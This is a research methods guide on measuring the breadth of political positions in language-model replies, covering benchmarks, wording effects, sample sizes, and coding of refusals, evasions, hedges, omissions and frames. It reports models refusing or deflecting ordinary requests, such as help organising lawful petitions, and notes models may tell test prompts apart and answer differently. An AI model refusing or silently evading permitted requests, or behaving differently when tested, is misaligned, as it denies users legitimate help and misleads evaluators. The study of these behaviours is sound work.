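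IssueBench measures which way a reply leans, not the range of positions it covers. A reply that gives equal depth to a cap, a tax, a ban and doing nothing would count as neutral, and so would one that only calls the issue complex. To measure the range of positions, a researcher has to code the same replies again for the positions they contain.

The templates may also affect the results. Chalkidis (2026), in *Templated or fully synthetic?*, objects that few real requests split neatly into a task and an issue, and that filling in the blank can produce positions hardly anyone holds, such as "climate change is good". He extended the method to requests for information and for opinions, and had Claude Opus 4.8 write prompts modelled on real ones. Three people then ranked 120 sets of prompts by how likely a real person was to have typed them. Real prompts had an average rank of 1.25, model-written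 ones 1.26 and templates 1.53, where lower is more realistic. The three people agreed only weakly, so the near tie between real and model-written prompts is less certain than these averages suggest.

Templates and model-written prompts gave systematically different estimates of the same model's stance. The difference was clearest with neutral prompts, where templates exaggerated how far the model leaned toward the phrase in the blank. Models also distinguished templates from other prompts more sharply than people did. A model that recognizes a test might answer differently, but Chalkidis did not test whether this happens.

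Real messages can't replace constructed ones, because they cover issues unevenly. Chalkidis found only four messages about the recent conflict between Iran and the United States and Israel. A researcher can instead use both templates and model-written prompts on the same issues, and be more confident in results that both sets produce.

### The Swedish election study

Bruinsma and colleagues adapted IssueBench to the Swedish election. They took 97 of their 107 propositions from three voting advice applications and wrote the other ten. They chose 77 templates that suited political writing, such as opinion pieces, speeches and policy briefs, and translated them into Swedish. They sent 148,302 requests between July 30 and August 12, 2026, about a month before the vote. Gemini 2.5 Flash then sorted the replies using the six IssueBench labels.

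Only 0.9 percent of the usable replies were refusals. The table shows each model's refusal rate and the number of propositions on which at least half of its replies to neutral prompts were neutral or ambivalent, or argued only in favour.

| Model | Refusals | Mostly neutral or ambivalent (of 107) | Mostly "only pro" (of 107) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Chat Latest | 0.2% | 77 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.6% | 43 | 27 |
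| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.9% | 31 | 21 |
| Mistral Large | 0.1% | 22 | 31 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.9% | 11 | 38 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.7% | 9 | 50 |

GPT Chat Latest, the OpenAI model in the study, and Mistral Large both refused almost nothing, yet GPT was mostly neutral on more than three times as many propositions as Mistral. A low refusal rate therefore doesn't show how wide a range of viewpoints a model expresses. An essay that argues only for a wealth tax counts as full cooperation, but it presents only one position. GPT's neutral texts might describe every position in the debate or none of them, and we can't determine which from the labels.

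Average scores can also hide the range. In 77 tasks about a third legal gender, Grok wrote 12 texts wholly or mostly in favour, 37 wholly or mostly against and 25 neutral ones, and refused three times. It argued both sides across the tasks, though many individual texts gave only one. The average score, −0.46 on a scale from −2 (against) to +2 (in favour), looks like mild opposition.

The models generally followed explicit instructions to take a side. On average, 83 to 93 percent of replies to positive prompts were supportive, and 97 to 99 percent of replies to negative prompts were critical. All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, but no difference between parties remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

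The neutral prompts may not have been fully neutral. In Bruinsma and colleagues' English example, the neutral version asks for an argumentative essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro". A writer given that assignment would probably argue for the euro. With neutral prompts, no model gave mostly critical replies on any proposition, and Bruinsma and colleagues caution that the wording and choice of propositions may partly explain this. Their planned check of 540 replies by human coders was also incomplete, so the counts in the table depend on one judge model.

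The models returned more blank replies (1,952) than refusals (1,301). DeepSeek produced 1,720 of the blanks, nearly all marked as having reached the length limit. Counting these as refusals would have raised DeepSeek's refusal rate from 2.9 percent to nearly 10 percent. The researchers discovered the blanks only in a later audit. Researchers should check for empty replies during collection and record them separately.

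### Balancing the wording

People on different sides of an issue often use different words for the same thing, and the choice of words may affect a model's answer. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues tested this with POLI-SHIFT, a set of prompts on ten contentious topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. They wrote pairs of questions that differed only in contested terms. In one pair, the first question was whether the UK should give military assistance to "the Ukrainian government" after "Russia's unprovoked invasion", and the second replaced those terms with "the Kiev regime" and "Russia's special military operation".

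Changing the terms reversed the side that the model supported in 16.9 percent of matched pairs for seven open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The figure was 4.2 percent for three closed models. Both figures average two formats:

| Models | Multiple choice | Free text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight | 24.0% | 9.8% | 16.9% |
| Closed | 7.3% | 1.2% | 4.2% |

The free-text rates are closer to ordinary use but less certain. For the open-weight models, the rate ranged from 7.8 to 20.5 percent depending on which judge model scored the answers. The closed models had a low rate overall but differed widely. GPT-6 Luna reversed in 20.9 percent of multiple-choice pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in at most 0.9 percent.

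Some of these reversals may be reasonable. "Unprovoked invasion" implies who is to blame, and Macmillan-Scott and colleagues acknowledge that such terms are not strict synonyms. But users who describe an issue in their own side's words may get replies that lean towards that side, and a researcher who uses only one side's words will misjudge what other users see.

Assumptions in the question had even larger effects. One prompt was "How does immigration depress wages and take jobs from American workers?" and its counterpart contained the assumption that immigrants pay more in taxes than they receive in benefits. Replies tended to accept whichever assumption the prompt contained. Telling the model the user's political views also shifted its answers, an effect that belongs with the persona prompts discussed later.

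A researcher can balance an open question by writing one version in plain terms, preferably adapted from a national survey, and others in each camp's language. For tourist lets, campaigners for a ban might write about "homes lost to tourists", and owners about "letting out your own home". Each version should leave the policy open and make no claim about causes or effects beyond what the contested term implies. People from each camp should check that the wording is what they would use.

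The researcher should collect the same number of replies to each version of the question and report each version's results separately. If a model recommends a ban whenever the question mentions lost homes, and no regulation whenever it mentions owners, the pooled replies would contain both positions, even though users asking either version would see only one.

### How many replies to collect

Suppose a model mentions the ban in 5 percent of its replies to an open question. If the replies are independent, the chance that all of *n* replies omit it is 0.95ⁿ. For 10 replies this is 0.60, so a researcher who stopped there would more often than not conclude that the model never mentions it. For 60 replies the chance falls to about 0.05.

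| How often the model mentions the position | Chance of missing it in 10 replies | In 60 replies | In 300 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of replies | 0.11 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| 5% of replies | 0.60 | 0.05 | below 0.001 |
| 1% of replies | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.05 |

As a rule of thumb, the number of replies to sample is 3 divided by the lowest frequency that matters. That gives 60 replies for a position that appears 5 percent of the time and 300 for one that appears 1 percent. Conversely, if a position never appears in 60 replies, the model may still mention it up to about 5 percent of the time. The sample needs to be larger when several positions are rare. With four positions that each appear independently in 5 percent of replies, the chance of missing at least one in 60 replies is about 17 percent.

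The researcher should choose this lowest frequency before collecting replies. Very rare mentions matter when the question is whether a model can produce a position at all. They matter much less when the question is what readers see, because nearly everyone who asks once will miss a policy that appears in one reply in a hundred.

The arithmetic assumes that every reply has the same chance of containing the position, but that chance can depend on how the question is worded. If the model mentions the ban in every reply to one of 20 wordings and in no reply to the other 19, its overall rate is 5 percent, but a thousand replies to one of those 19 wordings would never reveal the ban. A study therefore needs several wordings and several replies to each. Twenty wordings with 15 replies each would give 300 replies, though these are less informative than 300 independent ones if the replies to each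 wording are very similar.

Röttger and colleagues recommend a cheaper design for IssueBench, with about 250 templates and one reply to each. They found that it gave almost the same distribution of labels as their full experiment, at roughly a twentieth of the cost. The design is sensible for measuring a model's average stance, but they did not test whether it finds rare positions.

### Settings, interface and language

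*Temperature* is a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each word. At zero, the model picks the most likely word every time, so repeated runs give much the same text, and sixty runs of one prompt may reveal little more than one run. Bruinsma and colleagues used zero, which makes their results easier to reproduce. To measure how much replies vary for ordinary users, a researcher should use the setting users get by default and report it. Eight of the 12 questionnaire studies that Röttger and colleagues reviewed in 2024 did not report such settings.

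Length limits also affect coverage. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues capped free-text answers at 50 words, which is enough to detect a leaning but leaves little room to explain four policies. Bruinsma and colleagues allowed 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) and kept replies that the limit cut short. In a study of range, a viewpoint lost to truncation may look like one the model omitted, so the researcher should flag truncated replies.

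Automatic retries can hide refusals. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues resent some failed prompts up to five times, but sensibly reported refusal rates from the first attempt. A refusal rate also means little without the prompts that produced it. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 17.9 percent of multiple-choice prompts that began with a description of the user, compared with a refusal rate of 0.9 percent in the Swedish study, although the models differed too.

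Most large studies send prompts through an application programming interface (API), which lets software make thousands of requests. Bruinsma and colleagues used OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. People who use a chat app may get different replies from the same model, because the app can add a *system prompt*, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's message. The instructions might be to avoid taking sides or to keep answers short. The app may also draw on earlier conversations or switch between models.

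A researcher can collect the main sample through the API and then ask the app a subset of the questions, in new conversations with memory turned off. If the app's replies cover fewer positions, the researcher should not treat the API results as representative of what the public sees. If the app's system prompt is public, adding it to the API requests can help show whether it accounts for the difference. The record should include the exact model name and the date, because a label such as "GPT Chat Latest" can refer to a different model a month later.

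Each language also needs separate samples. Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, studied political bias in English and Chinese and concluded that researchers need to measure it separately for each language and context. Bruinsma and colleagues translated their templates to preserve their function rather than their exact wording, which suits requests that should sound natural. Contested terms need more care, since a neutral word in one language may have only partisan equivalents in another. Native speakers should write or check each version.

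When a model uses web search, its reply depends partly on which pages the search returns. A reply may leave out the ban because the model ignored it or because none of the pages mentioned it. Running the same prompts on the same days with search on and off shows how much difference the search makes. Saving the pages the model retrieved lets the researcher check whether any of them mentioned the ban.

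## Coding refusals, evasions, hedges and omissions

Coders need two labels for each reply, one for whether it carried out the user's request and another for which positions it expressed. Suppose a user asks for a speech in favour of banning tourist lets and the model instead gives a fair comparison of all four policies on the list. Coders who record only compliance would group this reply with "I can't discuss politics", even though it covers every position. If they record only positions, they would group it with the best answers to an open question and miss that the model did not write the speech.

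### The order of decisions

1. Check that a reply arrived. If the log shows that a content filter blocked the exchange, code an error refusal. If the connection failed or the reply is blank for no recorded reason, record a technical failure and run the prompt again.
2. Write down what the user asked for, then read the whole reply.
3. If the reply openly declines the task and delivers no part of it, code a refusal. Search for the same wording in replies to other questions. If it recurs, code a stock refusal, and otherwise a generated one.
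4. Mark each cautious passage as an empty or a substantive hedge. If the reply contains nothing except empty hedges, code the whole reply as an empty hedge.
5. If the reply does a different or weaker task without saying so, code an evasion.
6. List the positions the reply expresses. If it attempted the task, compare them with the positions the task called for. Any that are missing are omissions, and a reply with none missing is a full answer.

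Coders should also list any positions expressed in refusals and evasions. They should not code omissions in a refusal, because readers can tell from the refusal that something is missing.

The examples below are invented. Unless the table says otherwise, they reply to "What should the city do about tourist lets?"

| Category | Definition | Example | Borderline case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error refusal | A content filter returns an error in place of a reply | "Blocked for safety reasons" | A blank reply that hit the length limit is a technical failure |
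| Stock refusal | The reply declines in wording that recurs across different questions | "I can't talk about politics. Let's try another topic." | The same text plus a link to a search page is still a stock refusal |
| Generated refusal | The reply declines in wording written for this question | "I'd rather not weigh in on how your city treats tourist lets." | "I can't recommend a policy, but cities have tried caps, taxes and bans" is an answer |
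| Evasion | The reply appears to comply but does a different or weaker task | Asked for a speech for a ban, the model gives tips on public speaking | A speech for "firm limits" that never backs a ban is an evasion |
| Empty hedge | A cautious passage names no position, argument or specific doubt | "There are no easy answers here, and context matters." | "Owners and residents see this differently" is empty, because it doesn't say what either group wants |
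| Substantive hedge | A cautious passage states a counterargument, an uncertainty or a rival position | "A cap may fail if the city has no inspectors." | "The evidence is mixed" is empty unless the reply says what the evidence disagrees about |
| Omission | The reply leaves out a position in the reference range without saying so | The reply describes a ban, a cap and a tax, but never says that some people want no new rules | "Here are three of several options" lowers coverage, but the coder notes that the reply admitted the gap |
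| Full answer | The reply does the task and expresses every position the task calls for | The reply describes all four policies and gives a reason for each | A speech for a ban that argues only for a ban is a full answer |

Whether a borderline response counts as a generated refusal depends on how coders are told to interpret the question. "What should the city do?" could be a request for one recommendation or for the options. A study of range should adopt the second interpretation before coding starts. Otherwise, a model that explains all four policy options but recommends none will look as unhelpful as one that gives no answer.

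### Recognizing refusals

The rule of reading the whole reply and judging what it does comes from a codebook by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*. They collected 3,200 replies from 16 models to 200 harmful requests, and found that replies often announced a refusal and then complied, or announced compliance and then refused. Their coders ignore phrases such as "As an AI" when looking for a reason, because such phrases don't give one. Their frequencies come from requests about topics such as crime and weapons, and probably don't apply to housing policy, but the decision rules do.

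Their results also show why a list of telltale phrases is a poor way to detect refusals. Models that OpenAI and Anthropic released in early 2024 apologized in more than 90 percent of their refusals. By early 2026 the figure was between 0 and 4 percent. A researcher who counted refusals by searching for "sorry" would wrongly conclude that they had almost disappeared.

Li and colleagues distinguish between offering an alternative and supplying one. This distinction matters more for measuring range than the tone of the refusal does. The reply "I can't write that speech, but I could outline the debate if you like" expresses no position. If the reply goes on to outline the debate, it still refuses the speech, but the coder should list every position in the outline.

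Studies differ in how they treat error refusals. Li and colleagues left out the roughly 2 percent of requests that a filter blocked, because there was no text to code. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) counted blocks by a company's content filter as refusals. Neither choice is wrong, but the two studies' refusal rates don't measure quite the same thing.

The split between stock and generated refusals comes from Noels and colleagues, who use it to guess at the cause. They assume that errors and stock texts come from a separate filter that checks the prompt or the reply, while generated refusals come from the model's own training and may vary from run to run. This is a reasonable first guess, but repeated wording is weak evidence of a filter. Some of the older models that Li and colleagues tested, such as GPT-4o, refused in nearly fixed wording, and a short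 sentence like "I can't help with that" will recur in any large sample. The label "stock" should therefore describe only the text.

### Recognizing evasions

Evasions are harder to detect than refusals because they don't openly refuse. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how people react to refusals, describes replies that give general information nobody could act on, without wording such as "I'm sorry, I cannot". It calls the effect an "illusion of compliance".

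Some studies would miss far more than others by ignoring such replies. SpeechMap, a volunteer project that ranks AI companies by how fully their models comply with requests, codes about 64 percent of replies as complete, 28 percent as denials and 7 percent as evasive. Counting only the denials would miss about a fifth of the replies that failed to comply.

Liu and colleagues found a much larger gap when they asked models developed in China, in both English and Chinese, for help with lawful political activity, such as organizing a petition. In English, the models that didn't help usually said so, and only 2 percent of replies were deflections, compared with 23 percent in Chinese. These deflections pointed the user to official channels or qualified the help so heavily that little was left. Counting only open refusals would have made the models look considerably more forthcoming in Chinese than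 they were.

The 23 percent figure is an imprecise measure of evasion, though, because it rests on preliminary coding by two AI reviewers and the category includes "heavily qualified" replies. Some of those qualifications may have been substantive hedges, which give the user information. Under the scheme above, a reply that sends a would-be petitioner to a government complaints office is an evasion, while one that explains how to run the petition and warns of a specific legal risk is an answer with a substantive hedge.

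Researchers have faced the same problem in coding political interviews. *SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which systems trained on 3,445 question-and-answer pairs from interviews with American presidents and then classified 237 new ones. The nine labels included dodging, deflection, partial reply, general reply, declining and claiming ignorance. Human coders had little trouble telling clear replies from clear non-replies, but agreed less about the ambivalent answers in between. The top scores by automatic systems were .89 out of 1 on three broad classes and .68 on the nine labels.

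The system that performed best on the broad classes first chose among the nine specific labels, then merged them into the broad classes. This suggests that coders of model replies should also record the specific category first, even if the final report only distinguishes "answered" from "did not answer". Coders can probably judge whether a reply switched the topic more easily than whether it was ambivalent. This evidence comes from presidents answering reporters, so researchers should pilot the approach on model replies before relying on it.

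### Two kinds of hedge

Here are two invented replies about tourist lets:

- "Housing is complex, and reasonable people may disagree. However, it might help to weigh many perspectives, although every city is different."
- "A tax might pay for new homes. However, owners may pass it on to guests, although a cap on nights avoids that, and some residents want a ban."

Each reply contains "may", "might", "however" and "although" once, so they would get the same score on a count of cautious words. But the vague reply expresses none of the four positions, while the reply about the tax expresses three.

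A hedge that names a rival policy widens the range within the response by adding a position that the main text did not defend. A hedge that gives a counterargument, such as that owners will pass on the tax, adds a reason rather than a position, and belongs in the separate list of reasons if the study keeps one. An empty hedge adds neither, and it reduces the space for policies. In a 100-word reply, a 40-word preamble about complexity leaves only 60 words for them.

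Counting cautious words can therefore be misleading as well as noisy, because the count can rise when the range of viewpoints widens. If a model started replacing "this is complex" with specific objections, it might use more cautious words while presenting more positions. Someone tracking the word count would report that the model had become more evasive.

A coder can tell an empty hedge from an informative one by crossing out the passage and asking what the reader no longer learns about the issue. The hedge is empty if the reader loses only the fact that people disagree.

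An empty hedge has some value because it tells readers who thought a question was settled that it isn't. For this reason, *DELPHI* (Sun, Abzaliev and colleagues, 2023), an early study of how models handle controversy, recommended that models always acknowledge when a question is controversial. But it treated this as a separate aim from giving a comprehensive answer, and its results show why the two should be kept separate.

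One study tested five models on 2,281 Quora questions that human annotators had rated highly controversial. It counted the opening phrase "As an AI language model" as a sign of acknowledgement. It measured comprehensiveness by having a judge model decide whether each reply presented diverse and opposing views.

| Model | Opened with the phrase | Judged comprehensive |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 46.8% | 99.0% |
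| GPT-3.5 | 84.3% | 90.5% |
| Falcon 40B | 42.2% | 58.9% |
| Falcon 7B | 25.9% | 33.3% |
| Dolly | 0% | 17.0% |

GPT-3.5 used the disclaimer almost twice as often as GPT-4, so ranking the models by disclaimers would have put it well ahead, even though fewer of its replies were comprehensive. GPT-4 and Falcon 40B used the disclaimer about equally often, but their shares of comprehensive replies differed by 40 percentage points.

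These models are long out of date, and both measures were crude. The phrase refers to the speaker, not to any controversy, and could also open a refusal. The judge was an OpenAI model and may have favoured the two OpenAI models that ranked highest. It also had no list of positions to check replies against, so it could rate a reply as comprehensive if it gave one argument for a ban and one against but left out the cap and the tax.

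### Refusals and omissions in the same replies

Noels and colleagues measured both open refusals and silent omissions in descriptions of 2,371 political figures by 14 models from the United States, France, Israel, China and Russia. They prompted each model with "Tell me about" and a name, in each of the six official United Nations languages that it supported, and collected 156,486 replies.

The researchers found error refusals in the software logs and stock refusals by looking for identical texts. For the rest, a judge model compared each reply with a Wikipedia summary of the person and answered "yes" if the two broadly matched, "no" if they didn't, and "refusal" if the reply declined to answer. Refusals made up 3.3 percent of the replies, or about 5,200. Another 8.8 percent, about 13,800, were hallucinations, in which the model presented false content as fact. One reply described the politician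 Dmitry Pavlov as a professional boxer. The researchers excluded hallucinations from both measures because they thought a company was unlikely to deliberately make its model invent things.

To find omissions, a judge model checked each description of a person against three lists: serious international crimes, the rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and the United Nations' development goals. For every item, it classified the text as presenting the person as having helped, harmed, both or neither. If at least 80 percent of the models with a valid description mentioned, for example, that someone had committed war crimes, a model that didn't mention it was counted as having omitted it.

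The refusals often concerned people from the model's home country. The Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused most often when asked about Russian-born figures, and the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen refused more often about Chinese figures than about others. Google's Gemini, with its default safety filters on, refused most often about people from the United States and other developed countries. Wenxiaoyan, from the Chinese company Baidu, seldom refused to describe Chinese figures but had a high rate of omissions about them, so counting refusals alone would make it look open about Chinese politics.

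Noels and colleagues conclude that models typically either refuse or omit, and rarely do both. YandexGPT is an exception, with high rates of each.

The method may produce part of this pattern. A model can't omit anything about a person it has refused to describe, so each refusal removes a case from the omission count. Two models might withhold information about the same 30 of 100 politicians and describe the other 70 fully. If one refuses to describe the 30 and the other describes them but leaves out the accusations against them, the first will have a refusal rate of 30 percent and no omissions, while the second will have an omission rate of 30 percent and no refusals. A study should therefore also report the share of cases in which a model either refused or omitted something.

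### How far to trust the omission rates

Length is the most obvious problem, and Noels and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for it. Claude, Wenxiaoyan and YandexGPT stood out for omissions and gave the three shortest answers on average. DeepSeek's answers were nearly three times as long as Claude's. A short biography leaves things out regardless of intent. The researchers also note a possible effect in the other direction, since the judge model has more opportunity to read significance into minor details when a text is short. Asking every model for 200 words would remove most of the difference in length, but the study would then no longer measure what users get by default.

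The 80 percent rule depends on agreement among models, so it too misses whatever most models omit. The panel's make-up adds to this problem, since seven of the 14 entries come from American companies, including two versions each of Gemini and Meta's Llama. Noels and colleagues warn that a mostly Western panel may exaggerate the omissions of other models, because the panel determines what counts as worth mentioning.

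The rule can also hide omissions by those same models. If all 14 give valid descriptions, leaving out an accusation counts as an omission only if at least 12 models mention it. If the three Chinese models all leave out the same accusation against a Chinese politician and the other 11 mention it, only 79 percent do, so the method records no omission. Yet if national rules caused omissions, one would expect these models to share them.

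The requirement that enough models mention a crime also leaves few cases in some regions. Only nine of the 57 political figures born in China met it, so one omission more or less would change a model's omission rate for that group by 11 percentage points. The researchers call their omission results "not clear cut", and the comparisons involving China look especially fragile.

Refusals may reflect missing information rather than caution. In one example, the prompt misspelled the name of Clara Petacci, Mussolini's companion, and Mistral answered that it could rely only on its training data. Noels and colleagues respond that a model that lacks information about someone could have made something up, so declining may still be a sign of extra caution about certain people. That is possible, but coding refusals this way would count a truthful "I don't know" as evidence of censorship.

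A follow-up prompt can often show whether a model declined to answer because it lacks the information. DeepSeek declined to say anything about Liu Xiaobo, the Chinese dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize. If the model can name the 2010 winner, or describes Liu when asked in another language, lack of information doesn't explain the refusal. For tourist lets, a researcher could ask a model that declined the policy question what a cap on nights is.

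### When a balanced reply counts as a failure

A balanced reply can count against a model in one study and in its favour in another. For example, a model asked "Should the city ban tourist lets? Answer yes or no" might give the case for each side without choosing. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) coded balanced replies to its own yes-or-no questions as refusals, whereas Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) scores caveats and opposing views favourably and counts refusals separately.

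Each rule suits its study's purpose, because one study measured whether models follow instructions and the other whether they acknowledge more than one side. But the two refusal rates can't be compared directly. For the same replies, a model that always presents more than one side could have a very high refusal rate under one rule and a rate near zero under the other.

Under this section's scheme, the coder marks the balanced reply as an evasion, because the user asked for a yes or a no, and also records that it expressed two positions. If the study published both codes for each reply, readers who think the model was right not to choose can exclude such evasions from the failure rate.

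Some coding errors occur because the codebook lacks a category. When asked about Michael Collins, Gemini replied that two prominent people had that name, an Irish revolutionary leader and an American astronaut. The judge model used by Noels and colleagues had only the options "yes", "no" and "refusal", and it labeled the reply a "refusal", although it was a sensible response to an ambiguous question. Thomas and colleagues have a separate label for requests for clarification. A study of public questions needs one too, since "Which city do you mean?" is a fair reply to a question about tourist lets. The researcher can then name the city and code the model's next reply.

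## Coding positions, frames and emphasis, and checking the coders

Two replies can mention a ban on tourist lets and leave readers with different impressions of it. One might recommend the ban, while the other mentions it in half a sentence as something a few angry residents want. So after listing the positions in a reply, coders need to record how it presents each one. The researcher must then check that another coder would have recorded the same things.

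### What to record about each position

The whole response is the right unit of text for coding positions, because the question is whether a reader encounters a position, such as the ban, anywhere in it. Reasons need a smaller unit, the argument, which is a claim about a position together with whatever supports it. Sentences are easier to separate, but one sentence can contain two arguments, as in "A tax is simple, but a ban would free up homes," and a single argument about rents may take three sentences.

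Coders agree poorly when they choose which passages to label. For *The Media Frames Corpus*, Card, Boydstun and colleagues (2015) asked undergraduates to highlight any stretch of a news article that signalled a frame. Agreement on the stretches averaged between .08 and .23 across four rounds, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Card and colleagues consider this measure overly harsh because they gave the coders little guidance on where a stretch should start or end. A study of model output can avoid much of the problem by having one person divide every reply into arguments before the coders label them.

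For each position, the coder then records its status:

- *Endorsed*: the reply recommends the position or argues for it. ("The city should tax tourist lets.")
- *Attributed*: the reply presents it as somebody's view. ("Tenants' groups want a ban.")
- *Mentioned*: the reply names it as an option and goes no further. ("Some cities cap the number of nights.")
- *Rejected*: the reply argues against it. ("A ban would be a mistake.")

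If a reply mentions a ban only to reject it, the position still counts as expressed, because the reader learns that a ban is possible. But if a model rejects the ban in every reply, a coverage score alone would not show that.

### The Policy Frames Codebook

Coders also need a list of frames. Boydstun, Card and colleagues define 14 frames intended to fit any policy issue, plus a category for everything else, in *Policy Frames Codebook* (2020). They introduced the scheme in *Tracking the Development of Media Frames within and across Policy Issues* (2014) and used it to code American newspaper coverage of subjects such as immigration, smoking and the death penalty. The examples in the table are invented.

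| Frame | What it covers | Example about tourist lets |
|---|---|---|
| Economics | Costs, benefits and other money matters | Guests spend money in local shops |
| Capacity and resources | Whether there is enough of something | The city has too few inspectors |
| Morality and ethics | Duty, religion, right and wrong | Owners have a duty to their neighbours |
| Fairness and equality | How rights, burdens and rewards are shared | Hotels pay a tax that lets escape |
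| Legality, constitutionality and jurisdiction | Laws, rights and who has authority | Only the national parliament may ban lets |
| Crime and punishment | Rule-breaking and its penalties | Hosts without permits go unpunished |
| Security and defence | Threats and protection against them | Shared door codes invite burglars |
| Health and safety | Illness, injury and safe buildings | Many lets have no fire exit |
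| Quality of life | Daily routines and wellbeing | Suitcases on the stairs wake families |
| Cultural identity | A group's customs and values | Nobody is left to run the street festival |
| Public sentiment | What the public thinks | Most residents tell pollsters they want a ban |
| Political factors | Parties, votes and lobbying | The mayor needs the owners' votes |
| Policy description, prescription and evaluation | What the rules are or should be, and whether they work | The cap has halved the number of lets |
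| External regulation and reputation | Relations with other places and image among them | The next city complains that it now gets the tourists |

One passage can have several frames. Coders also choose a *primary frame* for the whole text, the one a reader is most likely to remember. This is often, but not always, the most frequent frame.

Much of the codebook explains how to separate frames that coders confuse. "Inspectors are expensive" is coded as economics, while "there are not enough inspectors" is coded as capacity. To tell security from crime, Boydstun and colleagues suggest imagining a dragon attacking a castle. Efforts to keep the dragon out belong under security, and a description of it destroying the castle belongs under crime.

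The codebook needs some changes before coders can use it on model replies. Boydstun and colleagues warn that everything can be about policy, and nearly every sentence in an answer to "What should the city do?" discusses a policy. The researcher should therefore leave out the policy frame or never allow it as the primary frame. The external frame is written for the United States and its states, so other places need their own version.

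Two of the rules also conflict. One puts any mention of an existing policy under the policy frame, even if the text doesn't evaluate it, and the other puts text that describes an existing law without evaluating it under legality. The sentence "The city already requires a permit" fits both, so a researcher has to choose one rule before coding starts.

Other rules may help coders agree but produce misleading codes. For instance, mentions of refugees are coded as health and safety. Coders can apply this rule consistently, but it would misrepresent a reply that discusses only refugees' legal rights.

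The codebook also helps coders spot endorsements that a reply only implies. Coders imagine a firm supporter and a firm opponent of a policy and ask which would be pleased to see the text in print. For example, a report that a tobacco company provides local jobs is implicitly favourable to smoking, even if it contains no opinion. The codebook has only three codes (for, against and neutral), so a coder considering four policies for tourist lets should ask the question about each policy separately.

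### Same positions, fewer reasons

Here are two invented replies to the question of what the city should do:

- "Some residents want a ban, which would cost local shops money. A cap on nights is possible, but inspectors are expensive. Leaving lets alone is free. A tax would raise money, so the city should choose that."
- "Some residents want a ban, so that they know their neighbours again. A cap on nights is possible, but the city has too few inspectors. Leaving lets alone respects owners' property rights. A tax would raise money, so the city should choose that."

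| Position | Status in both replies | Frame in the cost-only reply | Frame in the mixed reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | Attributed | Economics | Quality of life |
| Cap | Mentioned | Economics | Capacity and resources |
| Leave alone | Mentioned | Economics | Legality |
| Tax | Endorsed | Economics | Economics |

Both replies cover all four positions, and both recommend the tax. But someone who reads the cost-only reply will probably compare the policies by cost, and the tax is clearly the best by that measure. The reply leaves out people's reasons for preferring a ban or no rule at all, so those positions look like poor ways to raise money.

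Coders should record the frame for each position as well as for the whole reply, because a model might use four frames overall but discuss the ban only in terms of cost. They should also record whether each argument supports or opposes the position, since the economics frame covers both costs and benefits. If a model regularly describes what a ban would cost and what a tax would earn, the frame codes will look balanced even though the model presents the tax more favorably.

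### Studies that applied frames to models

*Measuring Political Bias in Large Language Models* (Bang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied this kind of analysis to eleven open language models. It separated the content of what a model says about an issue from the style in which it says it. The models are now old, but the distinction remains useful because models that take the same side can emphasize different things.

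Nadeem, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Framing Political Bias in Multilingual LLMs Across Pakistani Languages*, extended the approach to Urdu, Punjabi, Sindhi, Pashto and Balochi. Four models each wrote 1,000 headlines for and 1,000 against each of 11 topics in every language, about 440,000 headlines in total. GPT-3.5 then assigned each headline one or more of Boydstun and colleagues' frames. For each topic and side, the researchers calculated a *frame ratio*:

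frame ratio = headlines with the frame ÷ all headlines for that topic and side

If 300 of 1,000 headlines against the death penalty used the morality frame, that frame's ratio would be .30. The ratios can add up to more than 1 because a headline can have several frames.

On the death penalty, Claude and Gemini relied on moral frames, while GPT-4 and DeepSeek favoured policy frames. Every model had to write for both sides, so stance alone is unlikely to explain the difference in framing. People who used different models could therefore see the same two positions defended on different grounds.

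The researchers also measured the prominence of each person, place or institution as its share of all such mentions. On the rights of religious minorities, models that scored as more authoritarian on a political test tended to emphasize the state and its institutions, such as the Supreme Court. The same measure could show whether replies about tourist lets mention owners far more often than tenants.

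These results provide little evidence of what users see by default, because the prompts told the models which side to take. The frame coding is also uncertain. Nadeem and colleagues report that human coders checked a 20 percent sample and agreed with GPT-3.5 at a kappa above .7 (kappa measures agreement, allowing for chance). But in describing a check of the headlines' language, they call 2,200 headlines a 20 percent sample, when that is about half a percent of the full set. If the frame check was the same size, it was much smaller than 20 percent.

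The study also gave 13 models the Political Compass Test in all five languages. Most scored in the libertarian-left quadrant, and some moved towards authoritarian positions in the Pakistani languages. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) found that this test exaggerates the bias of some models, so the study's headlines are probably more useful than its test scores.

### Ranking what a model emphasizes

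A researcher can adapt McCombs and Shaw's comparison of news and voters to a model in five steps:

1. Ask the model many times what the city should take into account when it decides about tourist lets.
2. In each reply, record the order in which the considerations first appear and the share of words each receives.
3. Average these figures across replies, and rank the considerations once by order and once by space.
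4. Rank the same considerations by how many residents name them in a survey, or by how much space local news gives them.
5. Calculate the correlation between the model's ranking and the survey or news ranking.

Spearman's rank correlation suits the last step. It is 1 if the two rankings are identical, −1 if one reverses the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. If *d* is the difference between an item's two ranks and *n* is the number of items, and no ranks are tied, the correlation is 1 − 6Σ*d*² ÷ *n*(*n*² − 1). Here is an invented case:

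| Consideration | Residents' rank | Model's rank by space | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rents | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Noise | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Owners' income | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Tourism jobs | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| City tax revenue | 5 | 1 | 16 |
| Fire safety | 6 | 5 | 1 |

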